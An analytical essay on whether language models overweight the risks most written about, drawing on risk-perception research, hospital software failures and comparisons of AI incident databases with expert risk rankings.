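# Whether language models overweight the risks people write about most

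## What it would mean for a model to inherit a bias about risk

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. People use them to list what could go wrong with a system, estimate how likely each failure is, and draft safety documents. Their training text is an uneven guide to harm, because journalists, researchers and officials write a great deal about some dangers and almost nothing about others that injure as many people. Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. A model inherits that bias if, among dangers that do the same amount of harm, it emphasizes the ones its training text emphasizes.

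Suppose a hospital is about to replace its appointment system, and a manager asks a model to list the risks. The model lists hackers stealing patient records first, then the possibility that the software might discriminate by giving some groups of patients later slots than others, followed by privacy law and staff training. It leaves out the nightly job that copies new referrals from another database. That job can stop without raising an error, so the clinic's lists look complete in the morning even though they are missing referrals.

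That list is invented, but hospitals have had failures much like the missing item. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) investigated one in Columbus, Ohio, where a patient with a history of suicide attempts missed a mental health appointment in 2022. According to VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024), the new software marked the patient as a no-show but did not add the appointment to the queue that prompts schedulers to rebook, so staff did not make all three required phone calls. The patient died of an accidental inhalant overdose 42 days after the missed appointment. Eight days after the death, an administrator reported that no-shows were not reaching the queue, and the vendor recorded a fix 71 days after that report. The inspector general also found shortcomings in the clinical assessment and concluded that the lack of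 contact may have contributed to the death.

Nextgov's *Issues with VA's new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) reports that at another hospital, in Spokane, Washington, the same software sent more than 11,000 clinical orders to an "unknown queue", directly harming at least 149 veterans. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) describes one of these orders, for follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled the care, and the patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand. The department has since dealt with the queue. These cases show that the omitted item can do serious harm, but they are not evidence about what models omit.

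A list might start with hacking and discrimination because they have high salience, meaning that they are prominent in public or expert writing, whatever their frequency or severity. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) notes that global news coverage of AI risks leans towards societal, legal and rights-related ones. A person drawing up the list might go wrong through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *CogBias* (2026) includes this heuristic in its study of cognitive biases in language models. But the order may also be correct. Losing every patient's records to a criminal could be worse than losing a night's referrals, in which case hacking belongs at the top.

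### From training text to safety document

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages in building a language model. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from across the internet. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to improve its predictions. If writers follow "the risks of hospital software include" with "data breaches" far more often than with "silent import failures", a model that predicts well will do the same. The training objective rewards matching the text and includes no check of that text against hospital incident records.

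Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, then reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest. They also reward correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A program can't check a list of hazards in this way. Raters who know hospitals could teach a model to mention the nightly import, while raters who share the public's worries could push it further down the list. A skew in the finished model could therefore come entirely from post-training.

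A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Older methods split the system into components and trace the consequences of each way a component could fail. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which also covers unsafe interactions between components that are all working.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and some AI developers now include them in their safety policies. The argument typically runs from a top claim ("the system is acceptably safe") through a claim about each identified hazard to test results and records. Critics attack it by finding defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference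 or a piece of evidence. Health software in England follows a fixed process that includes hazard workshops, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report (NHS England, *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*). The two standards that define this process were open to consultation until September 2026 (NHS England, *Clinical Risk Management*).

A red-team plan sets out how testers will deliberately try to make a system fail, and divides their limited effort among possible failures. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes choosing which areas to test first, which threats to assume, whom to recruit, and which version of the model to give them. For GPT-4, OpenAI's priorities included the natural sciences, power-seeking behaviour and cybersecurity. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the usual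 aim as covering a system's entire "harm surface". No team has time for that, so *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends setting priorities through structured threat modelling. It also lists speculation about threats, without grounding in real-world intelligence, among the common failings of AI red teams. Such speculation can easily favour the most salient threats, whether or not a language model is involved.

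An omission from the hazard log carries over into the other two documents. If nobody lists the nightly import, the safety case contains no claim about it and the red team spends no time on it. The safety case can still look complete, because it has evidence for every hazard in the log.

### Mundane and structural failures

The failures that models might neglect can be mundane or structural, and calling them all "boring" conflates these two properties. A mundane failure is an ordinary operational fault, such as a stale configuration, a missed handover or an unread alarm. A structural failure is harm that arises from how parts, people, organisations or incentives interact, with no single broken part.

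A harm can be mundane without being structural, as when an import stops because a password expired and renewing the password fixes the problem. A harm can also be structural without any fault. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices. Every device worked as its designers intended, but the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the cars.

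Many serious accidents have both mundane and systemic causes. At the Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion followed the overfilling of a tower, alarms and level sensors did not work. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, traces these faults to deferred maintenance under managers who put short-term profit ahead of process safety. Leveson distinguishes the events that lead directly to a loss, the conditions that produced those events, and the systemic factors that allowed those conditions. The cause recorded for an accident therefore depends on how many of these levels the investigator examined. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, point out that the car had detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake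 under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

Risk discourse, the news, research, policy and forum writing about what could go wrong, may also neglect the two properties to different degrees. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the term "structural risk" to AI policy with large-scale examples: railway timetables that hurried mobilisation in 1914, and AI that makes nuclear deterrence less stable. Risk discourse may therefore contain plenty about arms races and very little about rental cars on ferries. A model trained on it could discuss structural risk well in geopolitics but miss it in a hospital basement. To test this conjecture, a researcher would have to label every harm separately as mundane or not and as structural or not. Researchers will disagree about the second label. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks where structural causes are "especially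 important" has vague boundaries.

### Naming, ranking and estimating

A model's output can be skewed in which harms it names, how it orders them, and what probability it gives each, and a skew in one doesn't imply a skew in the others. A model might list a cyberattack first but, when asked directly, estimate the chance of one in a given year quite accurately. It might also leave the nightly import off the list but call it likely to cause harm once a user brings it up. In the second case, the model can judge the hazard but doesn't mention it unprompted, so a hospital that only asks for a list won't learn about it from the model.

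Which harms a model names, how it orders them and what probabilities it gives them each need a separate measurement. To measure naming, a researcher can make the same request many times in different wordings and calculate each harm's share of all mentions. To measure order, the researcher has to decide how much more first place counts than tenth, and no choice of weights is obviously right. Probabilities are easier to check where there is a base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen before anyone considers the details of the case.

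### A ratio for overweighting

To call an emphasis too large, one needs something to compare it with. The reference distribution is an independent measure of harm, such as mortality statistics or incident records, broken down by kind of harm. (For harms from AI there are several candidate sets of records, and they disagree.) Write *m* for a harm's share of the model's output and *r* for its share of the reference distribution. Then

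W = m / r

A W of 1 means that a harm's share of the model's output equals its share of recorded harm. Above 1 the model overweights the harm, and below 1 it underweights it. If a harm accounts for 10% of recorded harm, fills 40% of the writing and gets 35% of the model's output, then W = 0.35 / 0.10 = 3.5. The writing overweights the harm by a factor of 4, so the model is a little closer to the records than its sources are. Because shares add up to 100%, the model must underweight the other harms as a group. Together they make up 90% of recorded harm but get 65% of the output, a W of about 0.72.

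The ratio gives the size of a skew and is silent about its cause. A model could reach 3.5 by copying the writing, or because its raters liked dramatic answers, or because the request itself contained the word "attack". The test of inheritance needs many harms at once. Let *d* be a harm's share of the writing, measure *m*, *d* and *r* for each harm, and fit the regression

log m = a + b log d + c log r

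The constant *a* sets the overall scale. The coefficient *b* gives the effect of more writing when recorded harm stays fixed. If two harms are equally common in the records but one has twice as much writing about it, its share of the output is 2 to the power *b* times the other's. The coefficient *c* gives the effect of more recorded harm when the amount of writing stays fixed.

Suppose that hacking and silent import failures each make up 10% of recorded harm, but writers give 40% of their attention to hacking and 2.5% to import failures, a sixteenth as much. Suppose also that hacking gets 35% of the model's output. Import failures then get about 2% if *b* is 1, just under 9% if *b* is 0.5, and the same 35% as hacking if *b* is 0. A model with *b* near 1 and *c* near 0 reproduces the writing's emphasis, while one with *b* near 0 and *c* near 1 tracks harm. Real models could well fall between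 the two, or have a *b* above 1, which would mean that they exaggerate the writing's emphasis.

The regression can't handle an item the model never names, which is the case that motivates it, because *m* is then 0 and zero has no logarithm. Researchers have to pool many runs or model separately whether an item appears at all. If writing and harm rise and fall together across the chosen list, the regression can't separate *b* from *c*. Researchers must usually estimate *d* from sources such as news archives, because developers disclose little about their training data. I think bad records are the most serious problem in interpreting a high *b*.

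If news coverage includes real harms that the incident records missed, then *d* contains information about true harm that *r* lacks, and the regression will treat the effect of that information as an effect of the writing. Even a model that tracked true harm perfectly would then seem to be partly repeating the emphasis of what people write.

### What frequency leaves out

Counting incidents treats a late letter and a death as equal. Feakins and colleagues give the standard definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Weighting incidents by severity can reverse a finding of overweighting. In the earlier example, a harm made up 10% of recorded incidents and 35% of the model's output. If each of its incidents does fifty times the damage of any other, the harm accounts for about 85% of the total damage. W is then 3.5 by count, which is overweighting, but about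 0.41 by damage, which is underweighting. Any claim of overweighting therefore has to state which reference distribution it uses.

A catastrophe that has never happened raises a harder problem, because its *r* is zero and W has no value. But an empty record is weak evidence of safety. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that after *n* cases without a given complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. This limit is the probability *p* that would leave a 5% chance of *n* cases in a row without the complication, and solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Fifty years without some disaster, treated as fifty independent trials, are therefore compatible with a yearly chance of up to 6%.

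The rule also doesn't justify assuming the 6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that adopting an upper bound out of caution can backfire in later decisions, and that analysts do better to use everything else they know. For future AI risks, that other knowledge consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. People can judge whether such arguments are good, but they cannot look up the answer in a table of incidents.

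Weighting risks by severity does not fix the ratio either. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity term appear infinite. That catastrophe would then take up the whole reference distribution, and any attention to the nightly import would count as overweighting.

Heavy discussion of an unprecedented catastrophe is therefore not necessarily a bias. It may even correct one. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that psychological heuristics and political forces lead societies to neglect rare catastrophic risks. A model that reproduces the discussion may be repeating a sound argument or an inflated fear. Neither W nor the regression can distinguish the two, because both measures work only for harms that have been counted, such as drownings, car crashes and misrouted referrals.

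## Whether news coverage distorts people's estimates of risk

Causes of death are among the few harms for which a researcher can fill in every term of the inheritance regression, because statisticians count deaths by cause every year. Mortality tables supply *r*, newspapers supply *d*, and people's estimates can stand in for the model's output *m*. Psychologists began collecting such data in the 1970s. The evidence that newspapers cover murders and tornadoes disproportionately has held up, but most of the evidence that this coverage makes readers overestimate deaths from these causes has not, although textbooks present both findings as settled. This weakens the most obvious argument for expecting the same distortion in a language model.

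### Judging by what comes to mind

The supposed link between news coverage and readers' estimates of risk is the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) explored it in ten studies in *Availability*. A person who uses it doesn't have to recall any examples, because people have a good sense of how easy the recall would be. In one experiment, participants had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guess correlated at 0.93 with the number that other participants actually named.

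Tversky and Kahneman also asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, and a typical text has about twice as many words with K third as words that begin with K. But 105 of the 152 people said the first position was more common for most of the letters. It is easier to search memory for words that begin with K, like "kitchen", than for words with K third, like "bake".

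Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that ease of recall is generally a good clue to frequency, since common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something else makes examples easier to recall. For example, words are easier to recall by their first letter than by a later one, and news coverage could make some causes of death easier to recall than others.

### The 1978 study

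*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) covers 41 causes of death, ranging from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to heart disease and broad groups such as "all disease". In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, picked the more likely cause of death from each of a series of pairs. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only about a fifth of each group picked stroke.

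In another experiment, 74 people estimated the number of US deaths per year from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and told the others that electrocution killed 1,000. The average guesses were too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, whether or not the cause was dramatic.

Lichtenstein and colleagues wanted to separate people's general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones from their mistakes about particular causes. They fitted a curve relating guesses to true frequencies, and counted a cause as overestimated if its average guess lay above the curve. Homicide killed about 18,900 people a year, and the group that was told the number of motor vehicle deaths guessed about 8,400, less than half the true figure. But the curve predicted a guess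 of only about 4,000 for a cause that common, so homicide counted as overestimated by a factor of 2.1. Diabetes killed about 39,000, and the same group guessed 2,100, a third of what the curve predicted. When this study says people overestimated homicide, it therefore means they underestimated it by less than other causes of similar size.

For the comparison with news coverage, the researchers read the local daily newspaper for 184 days of 1975 and counted the deaths it reported. Homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides (278 against 29). It reported no deaths from 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 36 tornado deaths, possibly all that occurred in the country on those dates.

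Combs and Slovic (1979) found a similar skew in a second newspaper. In a passage quoted in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, they reported about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases combined, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. Diseases killed about 92 times as many people as homicide did, based on the 1978 mortality figures.

The newspaper counts also partly predicted people's mistakes. The number of deaths the newspaper reported from a cause correlated at nearly 0.6 with how far people's guesses lay above or below the curve, a higher correlation than for any of the other seven measures the researchers tried. But guesses for deaths in pregnancy and childbirth were almost three times what the curve predicted, even though the newspaper had reported none. Lichtenstein and colleagues also noted that students may know more people who died in car crashes than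 of strokes. Personal experience could therefore have caused some of the same mistakes.

The researchers tried to reduce the distortion by telling one group that publicity and vividness distort such judgements, giving them examples, and asking them to improve on earlier answers. On average, 53.8% of that group came closer to the truth than the original participants had, compared with 52.4% of a group given no explanation.

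### Coverage is still skewed

The skew found in 1970s Oregon also appears in more recent national news. Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, searched 823,406 articles published by major US news outlets between 1999 and 2020 for 14 causes of death. In *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, Gardiner and Allan report one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, which means a terrorism death got more than 11,000 times as much coverage. Homicide fell between the two, with about 100 times as much coverage per death as heart disease, according to Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news*.

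Our World in Data compared US deaths in 2023 with coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. According to FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025), these outlets gave homicide and drug overdoses a larger share of coverage than their share of deaths, and cancer and heart disease a smaller one. FlowingData attributes this to news being about unusual events. Editors have never tried to cover a representative sample of deaths, and whether their coverage misleads readers depends on how readers use it.

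### Testing the readers

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that Lichtenstein and colleagues never statistically tested whether people misjudge dramatic and undramatic causes differently. They had only noticed a pattern in the causes furthest from the curve. Pachur searched for every article that cited the 1978 study and asked a professional mailing list for unpublished data. A dataset qualified if it covered at least 20 of the 41 causes and had both people's frequency judgements and a measure of media coverage.

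The search found 816 articles, only two of which contained a qualifying replication. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005), Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser tested 45 people in Germany and counted mentions of each cause of death in a large archive of German print media. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) tested 85 people in Switzerland and asked them how many deaths of each kind they could remember from news and entertainment. Including the original data, there were three datasets for a finding that had been in textbooks for decades.

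In each dataset, Pachur ranked the causes by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates, and put every ranking on the same scale:

relative rank = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of causes, and the scale runs from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. The distortion in coverage is a cause's media rank minus its actual rank, and the distortion in people's estimates is its judgement rank minus its actual rank. If, counting from the bottom of 41 causes, floods ranked 10th by deaths and 30th by coverage, the distortion in coverage would be 20/40, or 0.5.

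Pachur then classed 22 causes of death as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, using descriptions in the papers from 1978 and 1979, and left out two that the descriptions didn't clearly place in either group. As a check, 250 Americans rated how dramatic they found each cause on a nine-point scale. Pachur used regressions to estimate whether, among equally common causes, people's estimates are more distorted for the more dramatic ones.

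Pachur reports the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't, so 10 favours an effect as strongly as 0.1 favours no effect. Pachur treats values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

| Dataset | Coverage, by class | Coverage, by rating | Judgements, by class | Judgements, by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
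| United States, 1978 | 747 | 28,120 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 19,907 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All three | 2,430 | 210,914 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The media favoured dramatic causes in all three countries, although the German evidence is weak if based on the two classes alone. The matching distortion in people's judgements appears only in the 1978 data. Across the three datasets combined, a dramatic cause ranked 0.256 higher in coverage than an equally common undramatic one, or about ten places in a list of 41. In people's judgements it ranked 0.032 higher, or about one place, with a 95% interval from one place lower to nearly four places higher.

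Eight more datasets, all from the United States, include people's judgements but no measure of coverage. None gives clear evidence of the distortion by itself. But when Pachur added them to the other three, the overall Bayes factors moved to 0.40 for the classes and 0.67 for the ratings, both inconclusive, and the 95% interval for the effect of the ratings no longer included zero. The Technical University of Munich's press release *People don’t overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024) describes this wider analysis as another confirmation. That is too strong, because the data fit a small distortion in people's judgements about as well as none, though they don't fit one nearly as large as the distortion in the news.

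### Deaths among people they know

Pachur also tested whether people's estimates follow deaths among people they know, which participants in all three studies had reported for each cause. With actual frequency held constant, these reports predicted the estimates, with a Bayes factor of about 120. Media coverage did not. Its Bayes factor was 0.17, meaning the data were about six times as likely if there was no link.

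Pachur proposes that people consider where an example came from. Someone might remember a dozen murders from television but discount them, because television is a poor guide to how people usually die, while giving full weight to an uncle's heart attack. That would be sensible, because the deaths people knew of personally, which editors don't select, matched the national ranking somewhat better than media coverage did in all three datasets. But the evidence for discounting is indirect. These studies measured correlations and didn't vary the source of an example to see whether people gave it less weight. Another possible explanation is that people asked about deaths think of their families first.

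Hertwig and colleagues had already compared four accounts of how people make these judgements:

- People recall deaths or illnesses among their family, friends and acquaintances, and go by the number of cases.
- People go by how fluently they process the name of a risk, which depends on how often they have met it. The researchers measured this by counting mentions in print and, in a second experiment, by timing how fast people recognised the name.
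- People keep a rough running count of events from all sources, including the media, and their estimates drift towards the average.
- People know only the typical toll of a category, such as diseases or natural hazards, and apply it to every member.

Each account predicts how many people will choose one risk over another. If a group recalls 30 deaths from heart disease and 10 from breast cancer, the account based on acquaintances predicts that about three quarters will call heart disease the bigger killer. The researchers also shrank the numbers slightly towards the average to allow for noise. They tested the predictions on the causes of death from the 1978 study, types of cancer and infectious diseases.

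Recall from acquaintances and the running count did best, with predictions that missed people's actual choices by about 20 percentage points on average. Fluency missed by about 27 and category knowledge by about 29. The poor result for fluency counts somewhat against the idea that people simply absorb the emphasis of newspapers. But fluency clearly succeeded for cancers, where the number of mentions in print predicted people's choices at least as well as anything else did.

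One reason may be that people often know too few affected people to compare two risks. In the second experiment, which used only cancers and infections, participants recalled more cases of one disease than the other among people they knew in just 24% of pairs. In most of the other pairs, they knew of nobody with either disease. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people switch between strategies depending on what they can remember. If so, personal experience protects them from skewed news coverage mainly when a harm is common enough to have affected someone they know.

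Hertwig and colleagues' data also cast doubt on the flattening that Lichtenstein and colleagues found. People seemed to overestimate rare risks and underestimate common ones when the researchers predicted estimates from true frequencies, but the pattern reversed when they predicted true frequencies from estimates. Random error in the guesses can produce both results, even if people have no bias towards rare events. Similarly, a model whose guesses are vague and drift towards a middling number will have a W above 1 for rare harms and below 1 for common ones, whatever its training text emphasised.

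### How far to trust the reanalysis

Ranks are a coarse measure, as Pachur accepts. In the 1978 figures, strokes killed about 209,000 people a year, all accidents about 113,000 and all cancers 328,000. Someone who put strokes at 115,000 and got everything else right would underestimate stroke deaths by almost half without changing the ranking. Pachur fairly replies that ranks were sensitive enough to detect the distortion in the media and in the 1978 judgements. But for language models, the size of the risk estimates matters as well as their order. A team that divides its testing time in proportion to estimated risk can badly misallocate that time even if it ranks every hazard correctly.

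The samples are also small, at 74, 45 and 85 people. The number of causes probably limits the analysis more, because Pachur averages over the people in each study and compares about 40 causes. Only three datasets include both measures, and Pachur helped collect two of them. Even so, the upper end of the interval for distortion in people's judgements is about a third of the average distortion in coverage.

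The two classes are also circular, because Pachur drew them partly from passages in which Lichtenstein and colleagues described the causes that people had misjudged. Diabetes, for instance, counts as undramatic because the 1978 paper lists it among the underestimated "quiet killers". This makes the effect easier to find in the 1978 data, so it can't explain why the effect is missing elsewhere. The separate ratings of drama avoid the problem and give nearly the same result.

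The more important limit is which causes of death were studied. The list of 41 causes didn't include terrorism. Few people know anyone who has died in a terrorist attack, whereas almost everyone knows people who have died of cancer or heart disease, and official figures for these are easy to find. If people turn to the media when they have no examples of their own, the reassuring result may not extend to rare or new dangers, including most of the harms that people fear from AI. The three datasets can't test this conjecture.

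These studies also don't measure worry. Pachur accepts that news coverage may affect how concerned people are and what they want governments to do, even if it doesn't change their frequency estimates. A person could therefore mention terrorism first whenever danger comes up and still know that it kills very few people. Pachur describes the research on perceived riskiness as mixed. One study found differences between Americans and Hungarians that matched differences in their media, while another followed people over time and found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perception.

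### What carries over to a language model

A language model has no family or neighbours whose deaths it could compare with the news. Its training text includes some private experience, such as obituaries and forum posts about a parent's stroke, but only what somebody chose to write down. So if people are protected from distorted coverage mainly by what happens around them, a model lacks that protection. A person who keeps an accurate count of deaths from many sources may estimate risks roughly correctly, but a model that counted the deaths in its text just as accurately would reproduce the writers' emphasis.

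The German data suggest that a model that ranked risks purely by mentions in print would order the mixed list of causes of death fairly well, because mentions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with actual deaths. It would do worse on cancers, where the correlation with actual cases was 0.44, and badly on infectious diseases, where it was 0.23. The number of mentions is therefore a passable guide to whether heart disease kills more people than fireworks, but a poor guide to which of two similar diseases is more common. The hospital manager's question is closer to comparing similar diseases, because it involves many faults in a single piece of software.

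Models also have an advantage over most people in estimating causes of death, because their training text includes mortality tables. Participants in these studies had to guess how many people die of diabetes, but models are trained on official reports, medical papers and encyclopaedias that give the number. Whether a model's answer reflects that number or the volume of news coverage depends on how training stores the two. Nobody publishes annual figures for silent import failures, so a model has no statistics on that hazard, and it has no acquaintances whose experience it could use instead.

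## AI harms as written about, as recorded and as listed by models

Nobody records harms caused by AI independently of the news, as doctors do when they certify deaths. Researchers therefore often rely on the AI Incident Database, a public archive where volunteers collect news reports of AI systems that failed or hurt people. Some have compared the incidents in it with the risks that developers and academics write about, and one research group has compared the harms that language models name with those in the news. None of these comparisons includes all three of the risks people write about, the recorded incidents and a model's list of harms.

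### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

Developers who share an AI model on the website Hugging Face can attach a model card, a document that describes the model and should state its risks. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and developers had left the template's request for details unanswered in 52,983 of those. The sections that developers had filled in contained 37,401 statements about risk, many copied from other cards. Removing the repeats left 2,863 different risks.

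The team compared these with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles risks from published frameworks, and with the 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in January 2025. *The AI risk repository* (2024) now lists 1,725 risks. The team sorted all three collections into the repository's seven categories. Human coders had already labelled the repository's risks. For the other two collections, the team ran OpenAI's GPT-4o three times on each item and kept any category that came up at least twice.

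| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI failures and limitations | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The top row combines two categories. Discrimination and toxicity made up 27% of incidents, including an image search for "CEO" that showed eleven rows of men before its first woman, a Barbie doll. AI failures and limitations made up 24%, including a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. Developers wrote about both more often, at 44% and 37% respectively. Rao and colleagues think developers pay attention to failures and limitations because they build and test models themselves,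 and take the attention to discrimination as a sign that developers also care about fairness.

For each type of harm, W is its share of a group's writing divided by its share of recorded incidents. Researchers' W is 4.5 for socioeconomic and environmental harm, such as growing inequality or carbon emissions, 3.5 for overreliance and loss of agency, and about 0.5 for misinformation. Developers' W for malicious use, such as deepfake videos made by scammers, is about 0.2.

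Two of the study's main findings depend on how the categories are grouped. Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers' main concerns, described as governance, societal impacts and threats to human agency, explain fewer than 15% of incidents. The two categories that match this description add up to 6%, and the total comes close to 15% only if privacy and security is included. They also conclude that malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of incidents. This is true when the two are combined, at 35%, but the largest single category is discrimination and toxicity, which developers write about most.

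The hospital manager's invented list began with hackers, so a finer breakdown of privacy and security is more relevant to that example. Attacks on AI systems and leaks of personal information each made up 6% of researchers' entries. Among recorded incidents, leaks made up 7% and attacks 1%. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about successful attacks, so the true share of attacks may be higher.

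The researchers' shares are also not estimates of how often harms occur. People who write frameworks of AI risks try to cover everything, and usually list each risk once, whether it is common or rare. A category's share of the repository therefore depends on how many frameworks include it and how finely they divide it. Rao and colleagues used all 37,401 statements for this comparison, so a warning pasted into a hundred model cards counts a hundred times in the developers' shares. Those shares are therefore a poor guide to what developers think but a reasonable measure of salience, since a reader of the cards would also see the warning a hundred times.

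Labelling may explain some of the smaller gaps. When the team tested GPT-4o on the repository, the model put 32 risks under malicious use that humans had labelled differently. Those risks are about 3% of the repository, and malicious use makes up only five percentage points less of the researchers' risks than of the incidents. The 14-point gap for socioeconomic and environmental harm is much harder to explain this way.

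### A security ranking checked against incidents

Software companies use the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks, to decide which defences to build and which tests to run. For the 2026 edition, about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson, who both help lead the OWASP project, checked those scores against 6,639 incidents in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026). Most incidents came from public databases of software vulnerabilities, while 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of AI harms and controversies whose entries read like news summaries. Three language models labelled every incident, and a statistical model adjusted the count for each risk to allow for labelling errors.

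The experts' ranking of the risks agreed only weakly with the ranking based on incidents. Lambros and Wilson found a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is an exact match. The comparison covers only 17 risks, so the data are consistent with both chance-level and moderate agreement.

The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came 12th by recorded incidents. In this attack, someone puts instructions into text that a model will read, such as a web page, to make it misbehave. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend against prompt injection so actively that few attacks succeed. If so, the count is low partly because the risk gets so much attention, and a team that cut its defences because of the low count would be making a serious mistake. Any comparison of attention with recorded harm has this problem, because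 the records leave out harm that people prevented.

Persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in what an AI agent remembers between tasks, ranked fourth in the expert vote but 16th by recorded incidents. Lambros and Wilson think such threats are too new to have left much of a record. They also list availability and recency among the biases of such a vote, and their data can't show which explanation is right.

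Misinformation ranked second by incidents but 13th in the vote. Rao and colleagues also found that experts gave it less attention than its share of incidents, so the two studies seem to support each other. But much of the evidence in the OWASP comparison comes from the AIAAIC records, and nobody checked how many of their labels were correct. Many of those cases involved deepfakes, which do harm without exploiting the kind of language model weaknesses that the security experts were ranking. OWASP's August 2026 list gave the vote three times the weight of the incidents. Prompt injection stayed in the top two, and misinformation came seventh.

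### What the incident databases miss

Both studies treat incident records as a measure of real harm, but a harm must meet several conditions before it enters a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and get that record to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident.

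Disadvantages at each filter multiply. Suppose a sudden harm has an 80% chance of passing each of six filters and a slow one has a 40% chance. About 26% of the sudden harms then reach the database, but only 0.4% of the slow ones. If the two were equally common in the world, sudden harms would appear in the records 64 times as often.

Slow harms are less likely to be recorded, partly because of how incident databases define an incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two databases it uses define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be "sudden". Under these definitions, an AI-generated picture that infringes an artist's copyright can count as an incident, but a gradual decline in the value of artists' work can't. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns of the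 same gap for emotional dependence and subtle persuasion, which build up over months without a distinct event to report.

Journalists' and volunteers' choices add further gaps. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the media favour surprising or controversial failures, and volunteers submit only a small fraction of those to the AI Incident Database, almost all from English-language outlets. The number of reports attached to an incident doesn't show how much attention it got, because it often depends on one prolific volunteer. One such volunteer described searching for more reports only until time ran out. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC happened in the United States and 5.9% in China. Such databases also overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026),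 which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' own risk disclosures.

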